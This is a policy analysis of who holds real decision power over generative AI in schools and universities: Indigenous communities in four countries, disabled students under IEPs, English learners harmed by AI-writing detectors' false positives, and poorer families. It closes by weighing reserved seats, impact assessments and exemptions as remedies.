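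Monash itself has shown how easily staff might break such a rule. In August 2025 it held a webinar on respecting Indigenous knowledge with Worrell and Tristan Kennedy, a Noongar man who is the university's Deputy Vice-Chancellor (Indigenous). According to a note under the published summary, Worrell and Kennedy (2025), *PAAIR challenge conversation*, Microsoft Copilot helped to extract the quotations and paraphrase the speakers. The rule is undated, so the summary may have come first, but the rule would probably prohibit it now.

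It is unclear whether an Indigenous party could have stopped Monash, because the university has not explained who drafted the rule or who had to approve it. Kennedy is also a senior vice-president, so he has more influence over the university than a member of an advisory panel would. In the webinar he warned that AI developed without Indigenous perspectives could undo much of what Indigenous people had achieved in universities. The rule reflects the same concern, which is decent circumstantial evidence that he influenced it. But his approval would not amount to the consent of the Aboriginal peoples whose knowledge is at stake, because the university appointed him and, under the UN Declaration, a people chooses its own representatives.

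### The Southern Cross study

Quince and colleagues at Southern Cross University in New South Wales call for universities to share power. They planned a systematic review but found no peer-reviewed studies on generative AI and Indigenous communities in higher education. They then changed their criteria for which sources to include, analysed seven key journals along with reports from outside academic publishing, and sorted what they found into themes.

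The concerns that emerged were bias, inauthentic portrayals of Indigenous culture, the exclusion of Indigenous people from developing the tools, and a conflict between how generative AI works and Indigenous ways of knowing. The paper therefore argues that universities should support Indigenous leadership on digital matters, build cultural protocols into their use of AI and prioritise data sovereignty.

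Changing the criteria was reasonable, since the alternative was to report an empty table. But the study can only describe what people have written about the problem. It cannot show that co-governance produces better decisions than consultation, because no university had tried co-governance for generative AI. The argument for co-governance rests on the Indigenous right to decide, which doesn't depend on such evidence. A university would have to try co-governance to learn how to run it, who would sit on the body and what it would cost.

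### Aotearoa New Zealand

New Zealand's state schools largely govern themselves through elected boards. The Ministry of Education can advise a school about chatbots but usually leaves the decision to the school's board. Ako Aotearoa, the national centre for tertiary teaching, also gives advice, which universities and polytechnics are free to ignore.

The ministry made one relevant commitment before ChatGPT existed, when it signed the Algorithm Charter of 2020. In it, government agencies promised to bring a Māori perspective to the algorithms they develop and use, in keeping with the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. The charter is voluntary, covers agencies but not individual schools, and does not give any Māori body the power to refuse a system.

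In late 2025, New Zealand's Parliament removed state school boards' legal duty to give effect to the Treaty of Waitangi, though many schools announced that they would go on honouring it. The duty did not let an *iwi* (tribe) veto a school's software, but it gave Māori parents a legal basis for asking a board to justify its choice. They now depend more on the board's goodwill. *He Waka Eke Noa*, a comparison of Australia and New Zealand, finds that AI governance in general is still rooted in Western approaches that often push Indigenous rights aside.

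Māori have firmer control where they run the school. *Kura kaupapa Māori* teach in Māori and follow a Māori philosophy of education, and pupils' families play the main part in governing them. Their boards could refuse a chatbot on behalf of all pupils. However, only around a tenth of Māori pupils learn mainly in Māori. It is also unclear what rules on generative AI, if any, these schools have adopted.

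The clearest case of Māori control concerns the transcription and pronunciation tools built by Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs collectively to five iwi in the far north of the country. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. Its guardianship licence covers recordings like these, so anyone who wants to use them has to ask an organisation that answers to the community the speech came from. When the American company Lionbridge offered money for Māori speech data, Te Hiku turned it down. The refusal was effective because Te Hiku held the recordings itself.

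Te Hiku could not control other people's recordings. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and disclosed that it had trained the model on more than 1,300 hours of audio it classed as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly. They had refused another company and kept control of their own archive, but OpenAI had gathered Māori speech from the internet without asking them.

### Canada

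In 2022 four First Nations in British Columbia signed agreements that let them make their own laws on schooling from kindergarten to grade 12 on their land, a wider power than an ordinary school authority has. Each could pass its own law on AI in schools, including rules on pupils' data, and a provincial minister could not overrule it just because he disagreed with it. It is unclear whether any of the four has passed one.

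Many First Nations pupils attend provincial schools. Since 2024, every school board in British Columbia has been required to have an Indigenous Education Council, whose members come mostly from local First Nations. The council advises the board on Indigenous education and must approve how the board spends the money that the province sets aside for Indigenous pupils. It could therefore stop a board from paying for an AI tutor out of that money, but could only advise against paying for one out of the general budget.

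British Columbia also has a learning tool that First Nations govern themselves. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a provincial body led by First Nations, runs FirstVoices, an online collection of words, phrases, songs and stories. Each community's language team uploads its own material and decides what the public may see and what only members may see. FirstVoices is not generative AI, but it shows that software can enforce a community's rules about who may hear a story. A company building an AI tutor from such a collection would have to ask each team separately, which is slow but leaves the decision to each community.

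At Canadian universities, the written guidance comes mostly from individuals. Western University's *Inclusive, non‑Western Ethical Frameworks for GenAI in Higher Education* advises academics to include Indigenous scholars' work on AI in their courses, and cites the Southern Cross study on what existing ethics guidelines leave out. *Indigenous data stewardship stands against extractivist AI*, by Bhattacharjee at the University of British Columbia, reports that Indigenous peoples have repeatedly asked for caution. Either piece may persuade a lecturer to change a reading list or reconsider a tool, but neither gives a First Nation a part in choosing what the university licenses.

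### The United States

In the United States, section 8538 of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the main federal law on school funding, requires some school districts to consult tribes in their area before applying for most of the Act's grants. The consultation must happen early enough for tribes to "meaningfully and substantively contribute" to the district's plan. The requirement applies to districts where at least half the pupils are American Indian or Alaska Native, and to those that received more than $40,000 the previous year under Title VI, the Act's programme for Indian education.

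The law does much more to regulate when consultation happens than to give tribes power over the outcome. Tribal officials sign a statement that the consultation took place, and the district sends it to the state. If they don't sign within a reasonable time, the district can send its own evidence that it consulted them. Consultation must not delay the application, so the district can submit its plan on time even if the tribe objects to everything in it.

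Section 8538 does not mention AI, but it can apply to AI spending because some of the grants it covers pay for classroom technology. In July 2025 the federal education department told schools that they could spend its grants on AI. A district that planned to do so would have to consult tribes about it. It is unclear whether any consultation has covered AI. The signed statements would not settle this, because they confirm that a meeting happened but need not record what people discussed.

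Title VI contains a stronger but less noticed power. A district applying for the main Title VI grant needs written approval from a committee made up mostly of relatives of Indian pupils. The committee also includes representatives of any tribes that have land within 50 miles and children in the schools.

Suppose a district near a reservation wants to spend $30,000 on a reading chatbot. If it uses a general federal grant, it must give the tribe a chance to comment but can go ahead over the tribe's objection. If it uses its Title VI grant, the committee can block the chatbot by refusing to sign the application. If it uses local taxes, neither the tribe nor the committee has any formal role under these provisions. A district that expects opposition could therefore buy the same chatbot with money that doesn't require consent.

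Tribes that run schools have much more control, as do the roughly 35 tribal colleges, most of which have charters from tribal governments. But more than nine in ten Native pupils attend ordinary public schools, and it is unclear what tribal colleges have decided about generative AI. These colleges could be the clearest American examples of Indigenous authority over AI in education, because a college that answers to a tribe can permit, limit or refuse a tool without a state's permission.

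In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's council voted to banish the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit organisation that had recorded elders and held copyright in teaching materials based on their language. The tribe's authority over its territory let it keep the consortium off the reservation, but did not give it control of the copyrights. A tribe that found its recordings in an AI tutor would face the same difficulty, which is a good reason to settle ownership before recording begins.

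### Where a refusal would count

| Decision | Indigenous part in it | Could the Indigenous party have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI framework | First Nations people commented on a draft | No |
| Australia's draft First Nations Education Policy | Five national bodies helped to develop it | No, though their withdrawal would have hurt it |
| Monash University's AI rule | An Indigenous executive and Indigenous colleagues advise | Unclear |
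| A New Zealand state school buying a chatbot | Families may speak to the board | No, unless they control the board |
| Use of Te Hiku Media's recordings | Five iwi own the organisation | Yes, for those recordings |
| A British Columbia board spending money set aside for Indigenous pupils | A council must approve | Yes, for that money |
| An American district's general federal grant plan | Tribes are due a consultation | No |
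| An American district's Title VI grant | A committee must approve in writing | Yes, for that grant |
| A school that an Indigenous people runs | Its own authority decides | Yes |

In every row with a clear yes, an Indigenous body controls something the decision depends on, whether a school, an archive or the approval of a budget. Some of the most carefully worded commitments are in rows with a no. The number of yeses makes the four countries look better than they are, because most Indigenous children attend schools where none of these powers covers the main budget.

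A school board could close part of that gap by requiring approval for the use of a tool instead of for the spending. For example, its policy could require the local nation's written agreement before schools use any AI tool to teach the nation's history, language or stories, whichever budget pays for it. That agreement would have to come from the nation's own institutions, not a committee of parents. The board would keep its ordinary powers over other tools, such as spelling checkers and chemistry tutors.

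Some administrators will object that a nation with few staff would take months to answer, and that teachers would drop Indigenous content to avoid the wait. This is a real risk because many teachers already avoid the subject. Paying the nation for its time would help, as would an agreed collection of stories for classroom use, like the one Hawaiʻi's education department could set up. The approval rule is meant to respect Indigenous people, but without either measure it could leave pupils learning less about them.

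### Indigenous educators on adopting and refusing AI

Indigenous educators and researchers disagree about whether to use generative AI, so a school cannot assume that respecting Indigenous people means banning it. Kyle Turner, a Wiradjuri researcher, examined how AI might affect Australia's 17 Closing the Gap targets, which governments set to reduce Indigenous disadvantage. *AI could improve Indigenous lives, but comes with risks* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that Turner found clear advantages for education and for reviving languages, provided communities control the technology. The benefits in other areas were less clear, and the risks included predictive policing.

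In South Dakota, the Lakota AI Code Camp teaches Native high-school students to collect data and build their own applications, such as one that recognises local plants. Its founders include Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne engineer who also works on speech recognition for Indigenous languages. The camp suits a community that distrusts commercial chatbots but wants its young people to be able to build something better. University researchers sometimes work with communities on similar subjects. For example, *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) mentions a partnership between the University of Southern California and the Amah Mutsun Tribal Band to record knowledge of native plants.

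Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, make a more ambitious argument for taking part. They trace AI's bias partly to Western ideas about knowledge that exclude many other ways of knowing. If they are right, adding more Indigenous text to existing models won't be enough, and people will have to develop AI within Indigenous frameworks from the start. Indigenous researchers would then have reason both to build AI and to be wary of the products now sold to schools.

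Others defend refusing AI. In the Monash webinar, Worrell asked universities to honour people's self-determination, including students', in "refusing to use these systems". She has also written that AI has extensive potential to benefit Indigenous people. The two views are compatible, since a person can hope for community-run tools and decline the ones on offer. For *Relational Futures*, Carlson and Worrell surveyed 36 people and held yarning circles, a form of group conversation in Aboriginal culture, with 22. *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) contrasts what participants said with the common assumption that everyone will end up using AI. The sample is small and the research did not focus on schools, so it can show that such doubts exist but not how common they are. The full report (Macquarie University, 2026) recommends formal decision-making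 roles for Indigenous people in governing AI.

*Indigenous Futures in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by American educators who work with teachers and tribal knowledge holders, describes participation as a paradox. A people that takes part risks losing control over whatever it shares with the system, but if it stays out, the existing biases remain and other people's children go on learning from them.

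Whether a community should contribute its stories to a commercial model or build its own tool depends largely on whether it could withdraw them later. It generally can't withdraw them from a commercial model, so contributing them in return for better accuracy is unwise unless the contract limits their use. A community with its own tool keeps that ability, as Te Hiku did, but it needs money and engineers. *AI education and the responsibility to get it right*, by the Australian education charity Schools Plus, argues that Indigenous communities should lead the design and governance of AI. A government that agrees would have to pay for that work, but the Australian framework doesn't commit any government to do so.

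If a course requires a chatbot, an Indigenous student who refuses to use it because of how its maker obtained her people's stories may have to explain those stories, and why they matter, to a lecturer who has never heard of the issue. A university can spare her this by offering every student another way to do the work, without asking for a reason.

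## Disabled students, language learners and poorer families

Disabled students, students learning the language of their school, and children from poorer families usually have no councils or school authorities to speak for them, as Indigenous peoples do. Yet decisions about generative AI can affect them more than anyone else. A ban can take away the software a dyslexic girl uses to write, and money can go to a chatbot when a school needed another teacher.

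A group is represented when someone speaks for it where others make the decision, with the group's knowledge and preferably by its choice. The parents and teachers who campaigned for restrictions in New York and Los Angeles had every right to, but organising takes free evenings and some confidence in dealing with officials, and families short of both are less likely to take part. Heather Martin, whose ninth-grade daughter in Concord, California, has dyslexia, says in Michigan Public's *Screens are leaving schools fast* (2026) that she was the only one who mentioned disabled children when local parents discussed limits on screens.

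Colleges often exclude the accessibility offices that support disabled students from decisions on AI, or consult them far too late, according to EDUCAUSE Review. Its contributors also warn committees against treating one invited person as a representative of everyone, and against meeting when staff who serve students cannot leave their desks. Parents and students are also barely visible as contributors to Ghana's national AI strategy.

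### What the tools do for disabled students

Assistive technology is any equipment or software that helps disabled people do things they would otherwise find difficult. It can be as simple as a pencil grip. Generative AI can simplify a hard passage, describe a photograph to a blind student or break an assignment into steps. Klein reports that some programs that read text aloud also use it. The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) compares such tools to ramps, because they give disabled students access to the same lessons as everyone else. The paper also warns of biased results, weak privacy and too much reliance on software.

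Martin's daughter, Soraya, began dictating her writing and listening to books instead of reading them, and now has straight As for the first time. This is only one case, and it is hard to know how much the software helped. Speech-to-text is also much older than ChatGPT and may not use generative AI.

The research is strongest for these older functions. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues found that read-aloud tools improved the reading comprehension of students with reading difficulties by about 0.35 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student in that group from the 50th to about the 64th percentile. A chatbot's summaries may not help as much, because students can read them instead of the original text. Some tools also work worst for the people who need them. For example, voice recognition may misunderstand people with speech disorders, according to EDUCAUSE Review.

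A district could therefore ban chatbots and keep read-aloud software with little harm to most of these students, if it could tell the two apart, which is getting harder. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor whom Klein interviewed, says that some predictive text now uses generative AI when it previously did not. He expects odd cases where a teacher or parent asks whether a ban covers a tool that nobody had in mind.

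### When a child's plan meets a ban

In the United States, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act gives disabled children a right to a free and appropriate public education. For each child in special education, a team writes an individualized education program (IEP), a legal document that lists the teaching and support the school must provide. The team includes the child's parents and teachers, a district official who knows what the district can provide and, where appropriate, the child. They must consider whether the child needs assistive technology. Disabled students who need adjustments but no special teaching can have a simpler document, called a 504 plan after a section of a 1973 civil rights law.

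Parents have more power over special education than consultation would give them, but less than a veto. A school needs their consent before it first provides these services. It can later change the plan over their objection, but it must give them written notice, and they can demand a hearing. The child normally keeps the existing arrangements until the dispute ends.

If a disabled student's plan requires a tool that the district has banned, the plan prevails because district policy cannot override federal law. New York City Public Schools accepts this on its policy page. The Los Angeles screen limits have a similar exception, according to The LA Local's *LAUSD's youngest students will start a screen-free school year*.

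Soraya's plan lets her take notes with her phone, but her school now locks phones in pouches all day. Some of her teachers don't know what her plan allows, and she feels singled out when she has to ask for the phone. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Amid School Techlash, Accessibility Advocates Worry About Exclusion* that advocates fear teachers who are nervous about breaking a new rule will refuse such requests. But as of May, when EdSurge published the article, it had not yet found a student whom the new screen laws had blocked from using an assistive device, and the harm documented so far is mostly awkwardness and delay.

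A team also cannot write a tool into a plan if none of its members has heard of it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, visited eight school districts, and its *Students With Disabilities* (2025) reports that staff in all eight named limited knowledge of assistive technology as a key challenge. The auditors chose districts that differed from one another, which makes the agreement stronger evidence, though eight districts cannot represent the whole country. Four had set up specialist teams to advise schools, and officials said these teams had improved staff knowledge.

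Plans probably also leave out tools that every pupil already has. If every laptop at Alder Park can read text aloud, a dyslexic pupil's team has little reason to write that function into her plan, so the plan doesn't protect her when the district switches it off for everyone. Other pupils have no plan, and Andrew Kahn of Understood, a charity for people with learning differences, told Mollenkamp that these tools can help some of them too. A district that intends to ban a tool should therefore first find out who relies on it, and let those pupils keep it until their teams have met.

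The district does not have to supply a particular brand. If a pupil's plan calls for speech-to-text, a product without a chatbot may be enough, as long as she has time to learn it before her coursework is due.

### Detectors and writers of English as a second language

AI-writing detectors estimate whether a program wrote a text. Many measure how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their prose predictable too.

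In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven popular AI detectors on essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but were almost perfectly accurate on the eighth-graders' essays, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so students who had written their own essays could reduce their risk of being wrongly flagged by using AI.

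That study used only 91 TOEFL essays, and later accounts have misreported one of its results. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of them. In the original paper, that is the share flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. Teachers who run an essay through several detectors to be safe therefore add another chance of a false accusation with each one.

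The newer tests suggest that the rate of false positives depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. The false-positive test used only manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence on them. Of 13 detectors, six flagged at least 88% of these human-written texts as AI, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and four flagged fewer than 1%.

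Park and colleagues also tested the versions that Wordvice's human editors had corrected. Editing raised one detector's false positives from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%, so neither version is safe with every detector. However, the study tested freely available research detectors on their standard settings, and schools may not use any of them. It found that some detectors fail badly on second-language writing, but it had no native writers for comparison, so it is unclear whether they would do better on anyone else's.

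In 2025 Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, found that three commercial AI detectors were clearly more accurate than an open-source one, and that the best made almost no mistakes on longer passages. They tested reviews, news articles, novels and CVs, but no student essays. Turnitin has reported that its own detector, which many universities use, gives non-native writers significantly more false positives only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper notes anecdotes of teachers and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

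Even a good detector produces many false accusations if a university uses it on all student work. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, and a student hands in 30 during her degree. If the errors were independent, she would have a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰). In practice the errors probably cluster, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing style once is likely to do so again. A few students would then face repeated accusations, while most would face none.

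Students seldom have a say in choosing an AI detector. In April 2023 Turnitin added AI detection to the plagiarism software that universities already used. Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, complained that it had less than a day's notice and at first no way to turn the feature off. It disabled the detector that August, after calculating that a 1% error rate on the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before would have meant about 750 false flags. Lecturers may also paste essays into a free detection website without telling anyone.

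A student accused of using AI on the basis of a detector is also in a worse position than one accused of plagiarism. A plagiarism checker shows the supposed source, which the student and lecturer can compare with the essay, whereas a detector gives only a verdict and a score that nobody can check. Universities' usual advice not to rely on detectors alone is sensible, but a lecturer who has seen a score of 90% may find it hard to read the essay fairly.

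Bans create a different problem for language learners, because some translation apps use generative AI. New York lets English learners keep the tools they need. American law requires schools to help these students overcome the language barrier, but it gives them no equivalent of the IEP team, so schools don't have to meet with parents to decide which tools each child needs. In most schools, a teacher probably decides.

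### Access at home and at school

Dale reports that the Los Angeles halt covers an estimated 378,000 students but applies to their own devices only when they sign in with a school account. Students who depend on district laptops therefore lose access to the chatbot, while those with their own can keep using it outside their school accounts.

The income gap in teenagers' use of AI outside school seems to be real but modest. In Pew Research Center's survey of American teenagers in autumn 2025, 62% of those in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52% of those in poorer households. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, was more popular among poorer teenagers, with 14% using it compared with 7% of the wealthier group. Poorer teenagers are therefore not cut off from AI, though they may use it on a phone and a free plan.

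Losing access also matters only if the tool would have helped. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a general chatbot, a version designed to tutor, or neither. Compared with students who had neither, those with the general chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. If that result holds elsewhere, a school ban on general chatbots might even protect poorer students, while their richer classmates keep using them at home.

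Similarly, Beland and Murphy (2016) found that exam results in English schools rose by about 0.07 standard deviations after the schools banned phones, and that the lowest-achieving pupils accounted for the gains. A later Swedish study found no such effect, and phones are mostly a distraction, which chatbots need not be. Still, these results cast doubt on the assumption that restrictions always hurt disadvantaged pupils most. That concern is much better founded when a school bans an effective supervised tutor, because few poorer families could replace it.

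Other parents fear what adoption will do to poorer schools. Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles parent who supported the halt, wanted the district to spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants. "We need humans," she said in Education Week (2026). A Los Angeles teacher told Michigan Public's *The school year begins in LA with one big change* (2026) that his school has a laboratory but no budget for it, which limits what he can offer. Software is often the cheap way to fill such a gap, whereas a school with money would buy the equipment.

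Peru tried something similar on a large scale, giving laptops to pupils in poor rural schools. Cristia and colleagues found that the programme raised computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 but had no measurable effect on maths and language results. Poorer districts may also benefit less from AI because their staff have had less training. RAND found that by autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty American districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones.

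The best evidence for adoption comes from a tool that helps human tutors teach better. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from under-served American communities, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave some of the tutors an assistant called Tutor CoPilot, which suggested what to say next. Pupils of these tutors were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

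None of these studies measured whether schools employ fewer people after buying software, as Martinez Roe feared they would. A district could make this much easier to judge by stating, next to the price of any AI contract, how many hours of a teaching assistant's time the same money would buy.

### What a vote among parents cannot settle

Asking all parents to vote may not resolve these difficulties, because some tools matter a great deal to a few pupils and little to the rest, while a vote gives every family the same weight. The families of those few will usually lose, even if everyone is well informed and means well. Since a school owes every child a usable education, it cannot make one child's access to a tool depend on whether other parents like it.

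Suppose 600 Alder Park parents vote on banning generative AI, and 24 of them have a child who needs AI to read or write. If the other 576 favour the ban by 55% to 45%, it leads by 58 votes among them and still passes by 34 even when all 24 vote against it. The 24 can change the result only if the other parents are almost evenly divided.

A defender of the vote can reply that it should settle the general rule, and that exemptions can protect the 24. This is a good reply for disabled pupils with plans, and it lets most parents get what they want. It does less for pupils whom nobody has identified. Exemptions also work only for harms that a school can remove for one child at a time. Excusing language learners from a detector would mean sorting students by their English, and a bilingual student left off the list would still face false accusations. An exemption can't give a child a laptop at home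 or provide a teaching assistant whom the school never hired.

Exemptions can also embarrass the pupils who use them. Keri Rodrigues, who heads the National Parents Union and has four sons with school accommodations, told Mollenkamp that children might "choose to suffer rather than being singled out socially". Lindsay Jones, head of CAST, a non-profit that works on accessible teaching, worries that schools will move exempt pupils to another room. Schools can avoid this by leaving simple functions such as read-aloud on for the whole class, so that no pupil has to explain why they are using them.

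### Three remedies

Schools can protect these groups with reserved seats on the committee that decides, an impact assessment or individual exemptions. In an impact assessment, the district works out in writing how a decision will affect each group before it buys or bans a tool. An exemption lets a student keep a banned tool, or avoid a required one, if she or her family asks.

| Remedy | What it does well | Main weakness |
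|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | Brings in questions that others would not think to ask | The seat-holders can lose every vote |
| Impact assessment | Catches harms to people who never complain | The district is judging its own plan |
| Exemption on request | Solves one student's problem quickly | Helps only those who know about it and dare to ask |

Whoever held a single committee seat for "disabled students" would have to represent deaf, dyslexic and autistic pupils, whose needs can conflict. Several seats would be better, with pay, interpreters and evening meetings, though their holders would still be a minority on the committee. A district could strengthen their position by requiring the committee to answer their objections in writing. AI might also help families take part. Tanya Ortiz Franklin, a Los Angeles school board member, hopes for a tool that explains the district's budget to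 parents, according to Blume.

An impact assessment can cover more, and European law already requires one for risky uses of personal data. At Alder Park, assessors would check whether a blind pupil's screen reader works with the writing assistant, whether the assistant misjudges second-language writing, and whether homework needs an internet connection that some families lack. Before a ban, they would check who uses the tool now and what will replace it. New York has promised to add algorithmic bias and "equity impact" to its software review. American schools have reason to check accessibility themselves because the Justice Department recently delayed a deadline for schools and suppliers to meet accessibility standards.

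When families have to request an exemption, the work falls on them. LAist reports the criticism that they must assert a right and go through a process, usually a meeting of the child's team. Los Angeles supplies devices to more than 3,000 students through its assistive technology programme, under 1% of its enrolment. Many disabled pupils don't need a special device, so the low share doesn't prove that the district is failing anyone, but it suggests that the programme cannot replace tools that were on every laptop. Families may also struggle to get help if a school refuses their request. Mollenkamp cites a government watchdog's report that, after staff cuts, the federal office that handles civil rights complaints dismissed 90% of students' cases in the later months of 2025.

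Alabama and Tennessee avoid some of this by automatically exempting every student with a disability plan from their screen limits. Schools could offer other students a simple way to get an exemption, such as a teacher's note that requires no diagnosis.

If a district could adopt only one of the three, the impact assessment would probably protect the most people. It is the only one that deals with a bad detector before any student is accused, and the only one likely to compare a chatbot with a teaching assistant. It is also the easiest to do badly, because an official who already wants the product can fill in the form in an afternoon. The reserved seats are most useful here, if the people in them help write the questions and can publish their disagreement with the answers. Every assessment will miss somebody, so students also need a way to request an exemption mid-year and a named person who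 must reply within a few days.
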